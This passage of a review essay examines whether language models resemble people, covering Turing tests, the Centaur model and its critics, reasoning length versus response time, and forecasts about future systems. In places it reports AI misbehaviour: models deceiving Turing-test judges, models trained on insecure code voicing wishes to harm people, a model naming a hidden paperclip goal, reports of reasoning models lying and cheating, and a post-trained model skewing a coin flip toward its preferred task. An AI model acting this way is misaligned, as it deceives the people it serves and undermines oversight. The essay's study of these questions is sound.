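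The first four rows of the table show sensitivity, a measure of how well judges tell the two sources apart. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means the judges were systematically wrong. The last row shows the accuracy of a simple statistical classifier that used 12 text features, such as length, typos and punctuation.

| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
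| People picking the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model picking the AI | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model picking the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |

GPT-5's answers were more like people's than GPT-4's were, mainly because they were closer to people's in length. But the classifier could still distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's over 90% of the time, and GPT-5 itself could also do so with high accuracy. People did worse, partly because many still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4. Frequent chatbot users were better at recognizing GPT-5's answers, using their punctuation and lack of typos.

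This convergence is narrow because it concerns only the surface of short, correct answers. Leaving out wrong answers removes one of the main ways newer models have come to differ from people.

### When judges miss a difference that is there

Zhao and colleagues use these results to distinguish two ways of passing a Turing test. The machine's text may be so similar to human text that no judge could tell them apart, or it may differ in ways the judges miss. A win rate of 50% is consistent with both.

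Judges in the Finnish test did no better than chance overall, although Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that they would identify the model. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. But the judges' accuracy during the games varied with the cues they used. Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right, while those who probed the known limits of language models were right more often than wrong, though this second result could be chance.

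Games took 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each and were answering someone else's questions at the same time. The test included no weak program like ELIZA as a check on whether judges were paying attention. Excluding undecided verdicts, judges were right 52% of the time, but there were so few games that their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

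Judges with more expertise might be better at telling models from people. Jones and Bergen found that age, chatbot use and knowledge of language models had no consistent effect on accuracy, but they didn't recruit experts in AI or psychology, pay for correct verdicts or let people practice with feedback. They suggest trying all three in future tests. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

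Imitating a particular person should be harder still. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues acted as judges in chats of up to ten minutes, and picked the real team member over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend of the team member competed with the system to impersonate that person, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the rules banned questions about shared memories, the obvious way to check a friend's identity.

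Models that pass a Turing test in text may not pass one in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues judged correctly about 73% of the time.

### What a pass supports

Passing a Turing test most directly shows that a model can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat without the other person noticing. This matters for fraud, political persuasion and any job that consists of brief written exchanges. A victim of fraud loses the same money whatever the model is like inside, so these practical effects don't depend on whether it resembles a human internally.

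People have long disputed whether passing a Turing test requires intelligence. Some object that people too readily see a mind in simple programs, and others that the models win with superficial tricks such as slang and lowercase letters. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, since a machine that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it faces. But those people are competent too, so when both witnesses hold a sensible conversation, a superficial cue can decide the verdict, as colloquial Finnish apparently did. The tricks wouldn't work if the models weren't competent, but they may explain much of their winning margin.

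Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that a flawed contest doesn't discredit Turing's proposal, because early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it as a definition of the goal and never meant to stage contests. Philosophers have objected that a vast table of stored replies could pass the test without any thought.

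Passing a Turing test reveals little about a model's motives. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and they lied well, but in every game they were following a prompt to pass as human. The results show that the models can deceive when instructed, but not whether they would do so unprompted. A 15-minute game also can't show whether a model would keep its promises, hold a grudge or stay the same person for a month.

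## Same answers, different process

A judge in a Turing test sees only messages, and most other measures of humanlikeness also compare only answers. These measures test for output matching, not process matching, which is whether a model and a person arrive at their answers in a similar way. Even two people can reach the same answer differently. One child might recall the answer to 7 × 8, while another adds up seven eights. Both say 56, but they will probably differ in how long they take, which mistakes they make, and how they handle 7 × 18.

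### What a process match would be

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level is what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level is how it represents information and which steps it takes, and the implementational level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A shopper adding up a bill and a computer doing the same sum are alike at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level, because the shopper adds decimal digits column by column while the computer adds binary numbers. They also differ at the implementational level, because the shopper uses neurons and the computer uses transistors.

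Output matching is mainly evidence about the computational level. Language models run on computer chips, so they don't match people at the implementational level. The dispute is about the algorithmic level. For example, a model that repeats a list of digits might hold them in a limited store that loses items, as people seem to, or it might look back at the list.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could answer as a person would without being intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. After each message from the judge in a Turing test, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass a test of that length, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the conversations.

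No one could build such a table, since even one for repeating nine digits would need a billion rows. Language models aren't lookup tables, because they can answer questions nobody has asked before. But far simpler programs can also give the same answers as people through a different process. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For 50 rounds, the first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds swap. People usually switch machines several rounds after the swap.

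Suppose a player switches once, in round 55 of 100. A program that always predicts the previous choice will be right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if it plays the game itself, it never switches, because it ignores the payouts. Its predictions would score just as high on more players like this one.

### What Centaur predicts

The most detailed debate about whether language models reach their answers the way people do concerns Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They left Llama's parameters unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained these on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 records 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

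The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and cognitive models, which are equations psychologists wrote for particular tasks. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row.

| | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
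| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The scores in the first row are equivalent to giving each choice a probability of about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The other rows show tests of generalization. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 included games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with three. It also had no studies of logical reasoning.

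Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some games by itself, which they consider a much stronger test. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and know how many choices remain. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

Another result in the same paper shows that a close fit can reveal little about process. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to describe people's strategy, then used Centaur to find predictable choices that the description missed. Their revised description was a weighted average of two rules, one that counts favorable ratings and one that follows the most reliable expert.

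This small model, a rule that fits in one sentence, scored 71.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity (lower is better). Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters, scored 72.5, so the two predicted the choices about equally well. Binz and colleagues present this as a way to get from prediction to explanation. It does suggest that Centaur can help researchers find theories, although the explanation itself came from the small model.

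### The critics' experiments

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that the tests were not severe enough and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in their test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Yet University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the dispute note that Centaur had predicted people's answers better than specialized models did on digit-span tasks of the lengths used in its evaluation. It had probably learned how people perform on lists of those lengths without acquiring the memory limit that makes people fail.

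Science (2025) reported that critics also objected to Centaur's superhuman reaction times. Bowers says a prompt could make Centaur respond in 1 millisecond. This is weaker evidence about process than the digits are, because Centaur produces text and the figure is presumably a time it wrote, not its measured response time.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task description, which a participant would need, and found that Centaur could still beat cognitive models. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in a participant's earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one.

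Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text of the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", or deleted everything except the participant's choices. Centaur always did worse than with the original text, but it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after either of the first two changes, and on two of the four when given only the choices.

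Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Their results don't quite establish this, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions. If the transcript shows someone pressing both I and J, a good predictor should disregard an instruction to always press J. When only the instructions are missing, the transcript still describes what the participant saw and won, and a careful human reader could also work out much of the task from that. Centaur's success when given only the participants' choices is harder to explain away.

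Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on more experiments. They trained smaller models on Psych-101, then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. Their measure of what remains is

retention = (ln k − score with text removed) ÷ (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the negative log-likelihood from guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.69, so if removing text raised a model's negative log-likelihood from 0.44 to 0.48, retention would be about 0.84. A retention of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and a negative retention means it does worse.

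| What the model received | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Transcript without instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices and the list of permitted answers | −0.26 |

The small loss from removing instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's finding. But these models depended heavily on what participants saw and won, so patterns in earlier choices can't explain most of their success. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar placeholder text, since a model that only lacked information could still guess at chance level. Oh and Gobet didn't run the experiment on Centaur itself. They also note that the success with choices alone in Xie and Zhu's study came from two tasks that are not typical of the rest.

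The second test changed the order of earlier trials. This barely affected the trained models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. The predictions did change in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. The models therefore used order when it carried information, which they could not have done by just copying the last choice.

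Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play games by itself, as Binz and colleagues had. In the game where the odds swap after round 50, it predicted the next choice better than Llama but switched less reliably when it played. Some simulated players never switched. The choices it predicted came from a standard learning model instead of people, so this part of the study compares Centaur with a theory of human learning.

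The two teams disagree about the horizon task. Binz and colleagues reported humanlike exploration, while Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't change its behavior with the number of choices left. The first team compared total reward and an estimate of exploration, and the second compared how often players picked the better machine. A model could match people on the first team's measures and still not show the effect that the task was designed to reveal.

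Binz and colleagues have since answered one criticism indirectly, by showing that Centaur's gain extends to Psych-201 tasks outside its training data. This doesn't explain the 256 digits or the players who never switched, and it doesn't answer the objection in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur models only behavior because it proposes no mechanisms of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that replicating behavior indicates an underlying similarity to human cognition. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, so part of the disagreement is about how much they claimed.

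### Errors and response times

Errors can reveal more about a process than correct answers do. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players must discover from feedback whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep following the old rule or lose track of the new one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people did. In the earlier example of mental rotation, the vision model was as accurate as one group of people, but its errors overlapped with theirs hardly more than expected by chance.

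Such differences are good evidence against a shared process, at least for that task. Similar errors are less conclusive evidence for one, because a model can learn from text which wrong answer usually follows a question.

Time is another clue to process, because people usually take longer on harder problems. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, but a reasoning model can write more tokens before it answers. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of a model's reasoning predicted human response times across several kinds of problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for abductive reasoning, which is inferring the best explanation for an observation.

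Longer questions take longer to read, and in that study question length correlated with human response time at 0.669. Length alone could account for about 45% of the variation in response time. After the researchers removed its influence from both response times and token counts, the correlation between the two was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B. Using only correct answers made no significant difference for any model.

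But controlling for length doesn't control for difficulty, which could produce the correlation by itself. Call the correlation between tokens and response time a, between tokens and difficulty b, and between response time and difficulty c. The correlation that remains after removing difficulty is

(a − b × c) ÷ √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

If b and c are both 0.8 and only difficulty connects tokens and response times, the two will correlate at 0.64 and the formula will give 0. If a is 0.75 instead, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 that difficulty doesn't explain.

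Models write more on harder problems. In *OckBench* (2025), token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models. This may not require reasoning training. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary models told to think step by step increased their output on harder mathematics questions by a similar proportion. Any method that needs more steps for problems with more parts could show the same pattern.

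A correlation also doesn't measure total effort. In *OckBench*, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of the problems right, while a 397-billion-parameter version averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The two models' token counts could still correlate equally well with human response times.

Models still resemble people in which problems are hard for them, and machines often don't. This is evidence that models don't work like Block's lookup table, which would find every answer in one step. But they could still be recalling memorized solutions, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions. A better test would use problems that people solve equally often but at different speeds, and check whether the model's reasoning is longer on the ones that take people more time.

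Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's predictions with people's response times, which doesn't require the model to write out its reasoning. People tend to respond more slowly when their choice is harder to predict, so the researchers calculated how evenly each model spread its probability over the options. A statistical model using Centaur's values explained 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'. These figures include differences between groups in the data, such as some people being slower overall, so Centaur's uncertainty alone explains less than 87%. Centaur's uncertainty tracks people's hesitation, but this doesn't show that it deliberates as they do.

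### Looking inside

To compare a model with the brain, researchers give the model the same text as a person in a scanner and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer. They then use regression to predict the person's brain activity from those numbers. Binz and colleagues did this with scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a game. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared, although Centaur was not trained on brain data.

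In scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, the correlation was only an estimated 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant gain. Prediction was better around layer 20 than at the final layer. Intermediate layers sometimes match reading times better too.

A successful regression shows that a model's activity contains information related to brain activity. Two systems can contain the same information, such as which option paid out last, and use it differently. Regression also favors systems with many internal numbers it can draw on. A conventional cognitive model predicted the scans much less accurately, but it has only a few variables, so its lower accuracy doesn't make it a worse account of how people choose.

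Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular piece of information by changing or switching off part of the model, as Aoyama and Wilcox did with attention heads, and checking whether its answers change. Such interventions can also target written reasoning. Oh and Gobet cite Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model on risky choices and found a causal link between its reasoning and the accuracy of its predictions.

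Even if disabling one component of a model had a clear effect, that would show only how the model works. To compare the model with people, researchers need a corresponding change in people, such as a distracting task that makes them forget digits. If disabling the component produced the same pattern of forgetting, and left the model's other abilities as intact as the task leaves people's, that would be much better evidence of a shared process than the model and people recalling the same number of digits.

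### The trend depends on the criterion

In the Psych-201 results, reasoning models matched human answers slightly less well than their base models did. But the length of their reasoning tracks human response times, so someone who cares about how effort is distributed could call them more humanlike. Centaur, by contrast, gives more humanlike answers than Llama but can remember 256 digits, far more than most people can.

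The evidence that models are coming to solve problems in a more humanlike way is weaker than it may look. Earlier models usually gave short answers, which left little written reasoning to compare with human response times. If older models also write more on harder problems when prompted to think step by step, reasoning training may have made an existing similarity easier to see. To test this, researchers would need to prompt successive models to reason in writing about the same problems, then compare the length of each model's reasoning with the same set of human response times.

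### When matching answers is enough

Matching people's outputs is enough to predict their behavior under conditions like those already tested. A researcher who wants to know how new participants will choose between familiar kinds of lottery can test a model on choices it hasn't seen, without needing to know how the model works. Namazova and colleagues make this point with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

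Models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments do so much less reliably under new conditions. Oh and Gobet compared 14 models trained on Psych-101, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. For new participants in familiar experiments, all 14 beat the best base model without that training, but only three did in 18 new experiments. Eight of the models, matched for how much text they could process at once, scored similarly on the familiar experiments (0.509 to 0.537) but varied much more on the new ones (0.788 to 1.033), so their familiar scores gave little indication of which would do well elsewhere.

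It also matters how much a condition differs from the tested ones. Centaur still performed well when magic carpets replaced spaceships, but that change left the structure of the choice the same. Longer lists of digits are a more serious change because they test a memory limit that people have and Centaur lacks. Fatigue, distraction and time pressure could expose similar differences.

The simplest remedy is to collect some human data under the new conditions. Where that is impossible, as with a policy no one has tried, researchers need some reason beyond the model's good record on past experiments to think that whatever would change people's behavior would change the model's answers in the same way.

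## Using the trend to reason about future systems

People often use human behavior to predict what future AI systems will do. They argue that current models resemble people in some respect, that people like that tend to behave in a certain way, and that future systems will therefore behave that way too. For example, someone might argue that current assistants are considerate in conversation, and considerate people seldom betray those they help, even when they could gain from it, so future assistants will seldom betray the people they help either.

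This argument works only if models share whatever makes people behave that way. In people, a considerate manner and loyalty often have the same cause, such as caring about others. A model may have learned the considerate manner without that cause. The agreeable characters in Han and colleagues' study, for example, were agreeable mainly in how they described themselves.

Whether a resemblance to humans persists in future systems may also depend on which stage of training produced it. If it comes from pretraining on human text, it may weaken as developers do more training that rewards something else. If it comes from post-training, as omission bias seems to in Llama 3.1, it may disappear when developers change what they reward.

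A trend can reverse quickly. Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors rose among the GPT-3 models, but ChatGPT-3.5 seldom made them, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. Predictions about systems several generations away, or built by another method, need some reason to think that the cause of the resemblance to humans will last.

### How developers divide computation between training stages

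If a resemblance to humans comes from pretraining, pretraining's share of the total computation is a rough guide to how long the resemblance might last. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research organization Epoch AI. Its rough figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the methods behind reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training could have achieved equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

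Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computation used for post-training then grew tenfold every four months, fast enough to go from 1% of pretraining computation to 100% in eight months. That rate can't last long, because once post-training is as large as pretraining, expanding it further means expanding the whole budget.

At least one developer has passed that point. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model whose post-training took more computation than the pretraining of its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says "additional training and RL" made up 85% of the total computation. Some of that may not be reinforcement learning, since the previous version, Composer 2, first went through more pretraining on a mix of text with extra code, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

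Cursor builds specialized models on other developers' base models, so its figures may not apply to general assistants, for which there is little public data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as still a small fraction of the training cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind and Meta train their models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, but its workload doesn't measure how much computation its customers use for it.

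More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make pretraining less important. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining should get the largest share of a fixed compute budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning grows as pretraining improves.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of how much a stage of training shapes a model. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks, with relatively few updates to the model's parameters. A model trained with equal computation for pretraining and reinforcement learning could therefore remain closer to its base model than the even split suggests.

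### Post-training selects a humanlike character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate the characters in its training text, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots, and that post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant is still built on human text, and we can often predict its behavior by asking what sort of person would act that way. Anthropic's short summary of the work, also titled *The persona selection model*, adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't humanlike.

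Their best evidence is that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. The difference makes sense if training changes what the model infers about the Assistant's character, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious and someone who writes bad code on request is not. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

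Marks and colleagues also discuss behavior that seems to count against their view, such as models claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicting itself twice in one reply about whether 3 + 5 = 8. They attribute these mistakes to the underlying model's limited ability to play the character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. This is plausible for arithmetic, but if we can explain every strange behavior this way, it becomes hard to find evidence against the theory.

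A more serious problem for predicting models' behavior from human behavior is that the selected character may not resemble a typical person. It may know far more than anyone, be kinder than most people, and draw on fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a well-known example from writing about dangerous AI. Pretraining text now includes descriptions of earlier assistants, so later models may increasingly imitate them. The character could become less like a person even if the model played it as consistently as before.

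Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training to allow more behavior that doesn't come from any simulated character. They say they did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

An experiment with chess suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen what a model already prefers. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on artificial examples of reasoning, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred, while on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. Models that were better at predicting human games after pretraining also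 did better after reinforcement learning. Pretraining on human games can therefore help a model learn to play moves that it would hardly ever have chosen by imitation.

### Reinforcement learning replaces imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that current models get most of their abilities from imitating people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he gives a partly invented example in which a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after outcome-based reinforcement learning. If we count each doubling of the chance as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits, preference training 3 and reinforcement learning 5.

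Removing a human error can still take only a few bits. In the invented bat-and-ball example, raising the probability of the correct answer from 30%, the rate among people, to Model X's 98% takes fewer than two bits. Pretraining can therefore supply nearly all of a model's ability while later training determines whether it answers as people do.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes expects that imitation will no longer be the main source of behavior in more advanced systems. If language models continue to rely mainly on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people have written, and a different kind of AI will overtake them. If developers do get language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be by training them to find whatever actions achieve a goal. He expects a system that pursues goals this way to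 be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress as humanity has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that the only method that would work for that long is selecting ideas by whether they help achieve goals, and that the influence of pretraining would gradually fade.

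A reader of the essay objects that human inventors also pursue goals, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might not be ruthless either. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. His argument therefore depends on a limit that future language models might overcome. His evidence that the change has already begun is also weak, since it consists partly of users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

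Reinforcement learning could also replace imitation more slowly because of how much computation it needs. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI responds that he based this estimate largely on OpenAI charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more efficient.

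Byrnes thinks language models will be overtaken by "brain-like" AI, which would use the same kinds of learning and planning algorithms as the human brain. Although its algorithms would be more humanlike than those of current models, he expects its behavior to be less so, because people also have innate social drives and nobody knows how to program those. If he is right, trends among language models are a poor guide to such systems.

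### Resemblance splits

A third position is that models will become less like people in reasoning that developers can check, but stay close to them in manner and in preferences that have no right answer. Of the earlier studies, *Behavioral Economics of AI* comes closest to this view, since Bini and colleagues found that newer models had more accurate beliefs but more humanlike preferences. The convincing personas in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests also fit it.

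Where models depart from human behavior may depend on how easily developers can repeat a task, as well as on whether someone can check the answer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that developers need to repeat a task thousands of times under identical conditions to train a model on it. They can do this in coding by giving each attempt its own copy of the software. Checking whether a model has ordered the right item from an online shop is just as easy, but the shop would block a thousand bots trying at once. The essay gives this as one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. If this is right, we should expect models to depart from human behavior first on tasks that are easy to check and repeat.

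The main weakness of this position is that developers still train behavior that no program checks. Raters reward considerate replies, and models now give kinder answers than the people they are asked to imitate. In Psych-201, post-training lowered the match with human behavior in every domain of psychology, and the gap grew in newer Qwen models. Models that learn to calculate in mathematics may also do so when making choices about risk. The position is more convincing if it applies only to preferences that neither raters nor automatic checks affect, but there may be few of these.

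### Will future systems neglect base rates?

Suppose 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. In 100 cab accidents, we expect the witness to call 12 of the 15 blue cabs blue, along with 17 of the 85 green ones. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. People often answer 80%, which neglects the base rate, the small share of cabs that are blue.

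Future AI systems may not make this mistake, even though people do and models learn from people, because a program can generate thousands of such problems and check every answer. Suppose a model initially gives the common human answer, 80%, in 60% of its attempts and the correct answer, 41%, in 10%. If training rewards the correct answer with r/β = 5 in the exponential tilt formula, the ideal result is a model that answers 41% about 94% of the time and 80% only 4% of the time. The model's strong initial resemblance to people therefore tells us almost nothing about how it will answer after training.

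A reasonable guess might be a 10% chance that leading reasoning models will usually make this error when a problem states all the numbers. The chance should be higher for practical judgments in which the model has to notice that a base rate matters and find it, such as diagnosing a rare disease from a patient's notes. The models in Avena and colleagues' study did much worse on counterintuitive probability exercises than on textbook ones, so success on familiar problems may not carry over.

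The estimate should rise if new reasoning models repeatedly give the same wrong answers as people on newly written problems, especially over several generations. Scattered errors of other kinds would show that the models are unreliable, but not that they neglect base rates as people do. The estimate for practical judgments should fall if models stay accurate when the base rate appears only once in a long document.

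### Will framing sway future systems?

Framing is different because there is often no correct choice to reward. In Kahneman and Tversky's scenarios, people tend to switch from the certain $1,500 to the gamble when the description changes, but a program can't mark either choice, taken alone, as wrong. If training gives both choices the same reward, the exponential tilt formula leaves their probabilities unchanged, so a framing effect learned from human text could remain after training.

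However, this argument doesn't require the effect to stay humanlike, and the evidence from existing models is mixed. Three of the large models that Bini and colleagues tested chose as most people do, but the newer models that Kraishan tested moved the opposite way on average. In gpt-oss-120b, the effect depended on whether Bose's instructions named it.

Framing is therefore more likely to have some effect on future systems than to affect them as it affects people. Rough estimates might be 65% for any substantial effect and 35% for one in the human direction, both well above the 10% for textbook base-rate problems. Finding no pressure to remove a bias is weaker evidence that it will persist than finding a cause that would preserve it.

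Developers could lower both estimates by rewarding models for making the same choice under both descriptions. The estimates should rise if newly written scenarios produce a stable effect, close to the human one in direction and size, across several generations of models. Knowing whether the effect appears in base models and survives each later stage of training would also help.

### Evidence from leading models

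Most comparisons between base and post-trained models use open models that are far less capable than the leading commercial ones. Differences that grow with size among open models might keep growing, level off or reverse in larger ones. Heavier reinforcement learning could also have effects that a small amount doesn't.

Developers can make these comparisons privately, and Marks and colleagues report one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model continue a user's message, rather than reply as the assistant, in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task the assistant prefers and a harmful one it tends to avoid. In one version, the model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. This comparison doesn't measure resemblance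 to people, but a developer could run the Psych-201 experiments on both its base and post-trained models and publish the results without releasing the base model.

A trend over a few generations may also reflect business decisions. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 partly because competition left too little time to apply the new post-training methods to a larger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" but is on hold until the returns from reasoning training slow. If developers start expanding pretraining again, the balance between pretraining and post-training could change again.

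Developers can change a model's manner even more directly. Marks and colleagues list several ways to handle an assistant's expressions of emotion, including training it to deny having emotions, training it to express whichever emotions users like best, and interfering as little as possible. Switching between these policies could make a developer's next assistant seem much more or less human without changing what the base model had learned about people.
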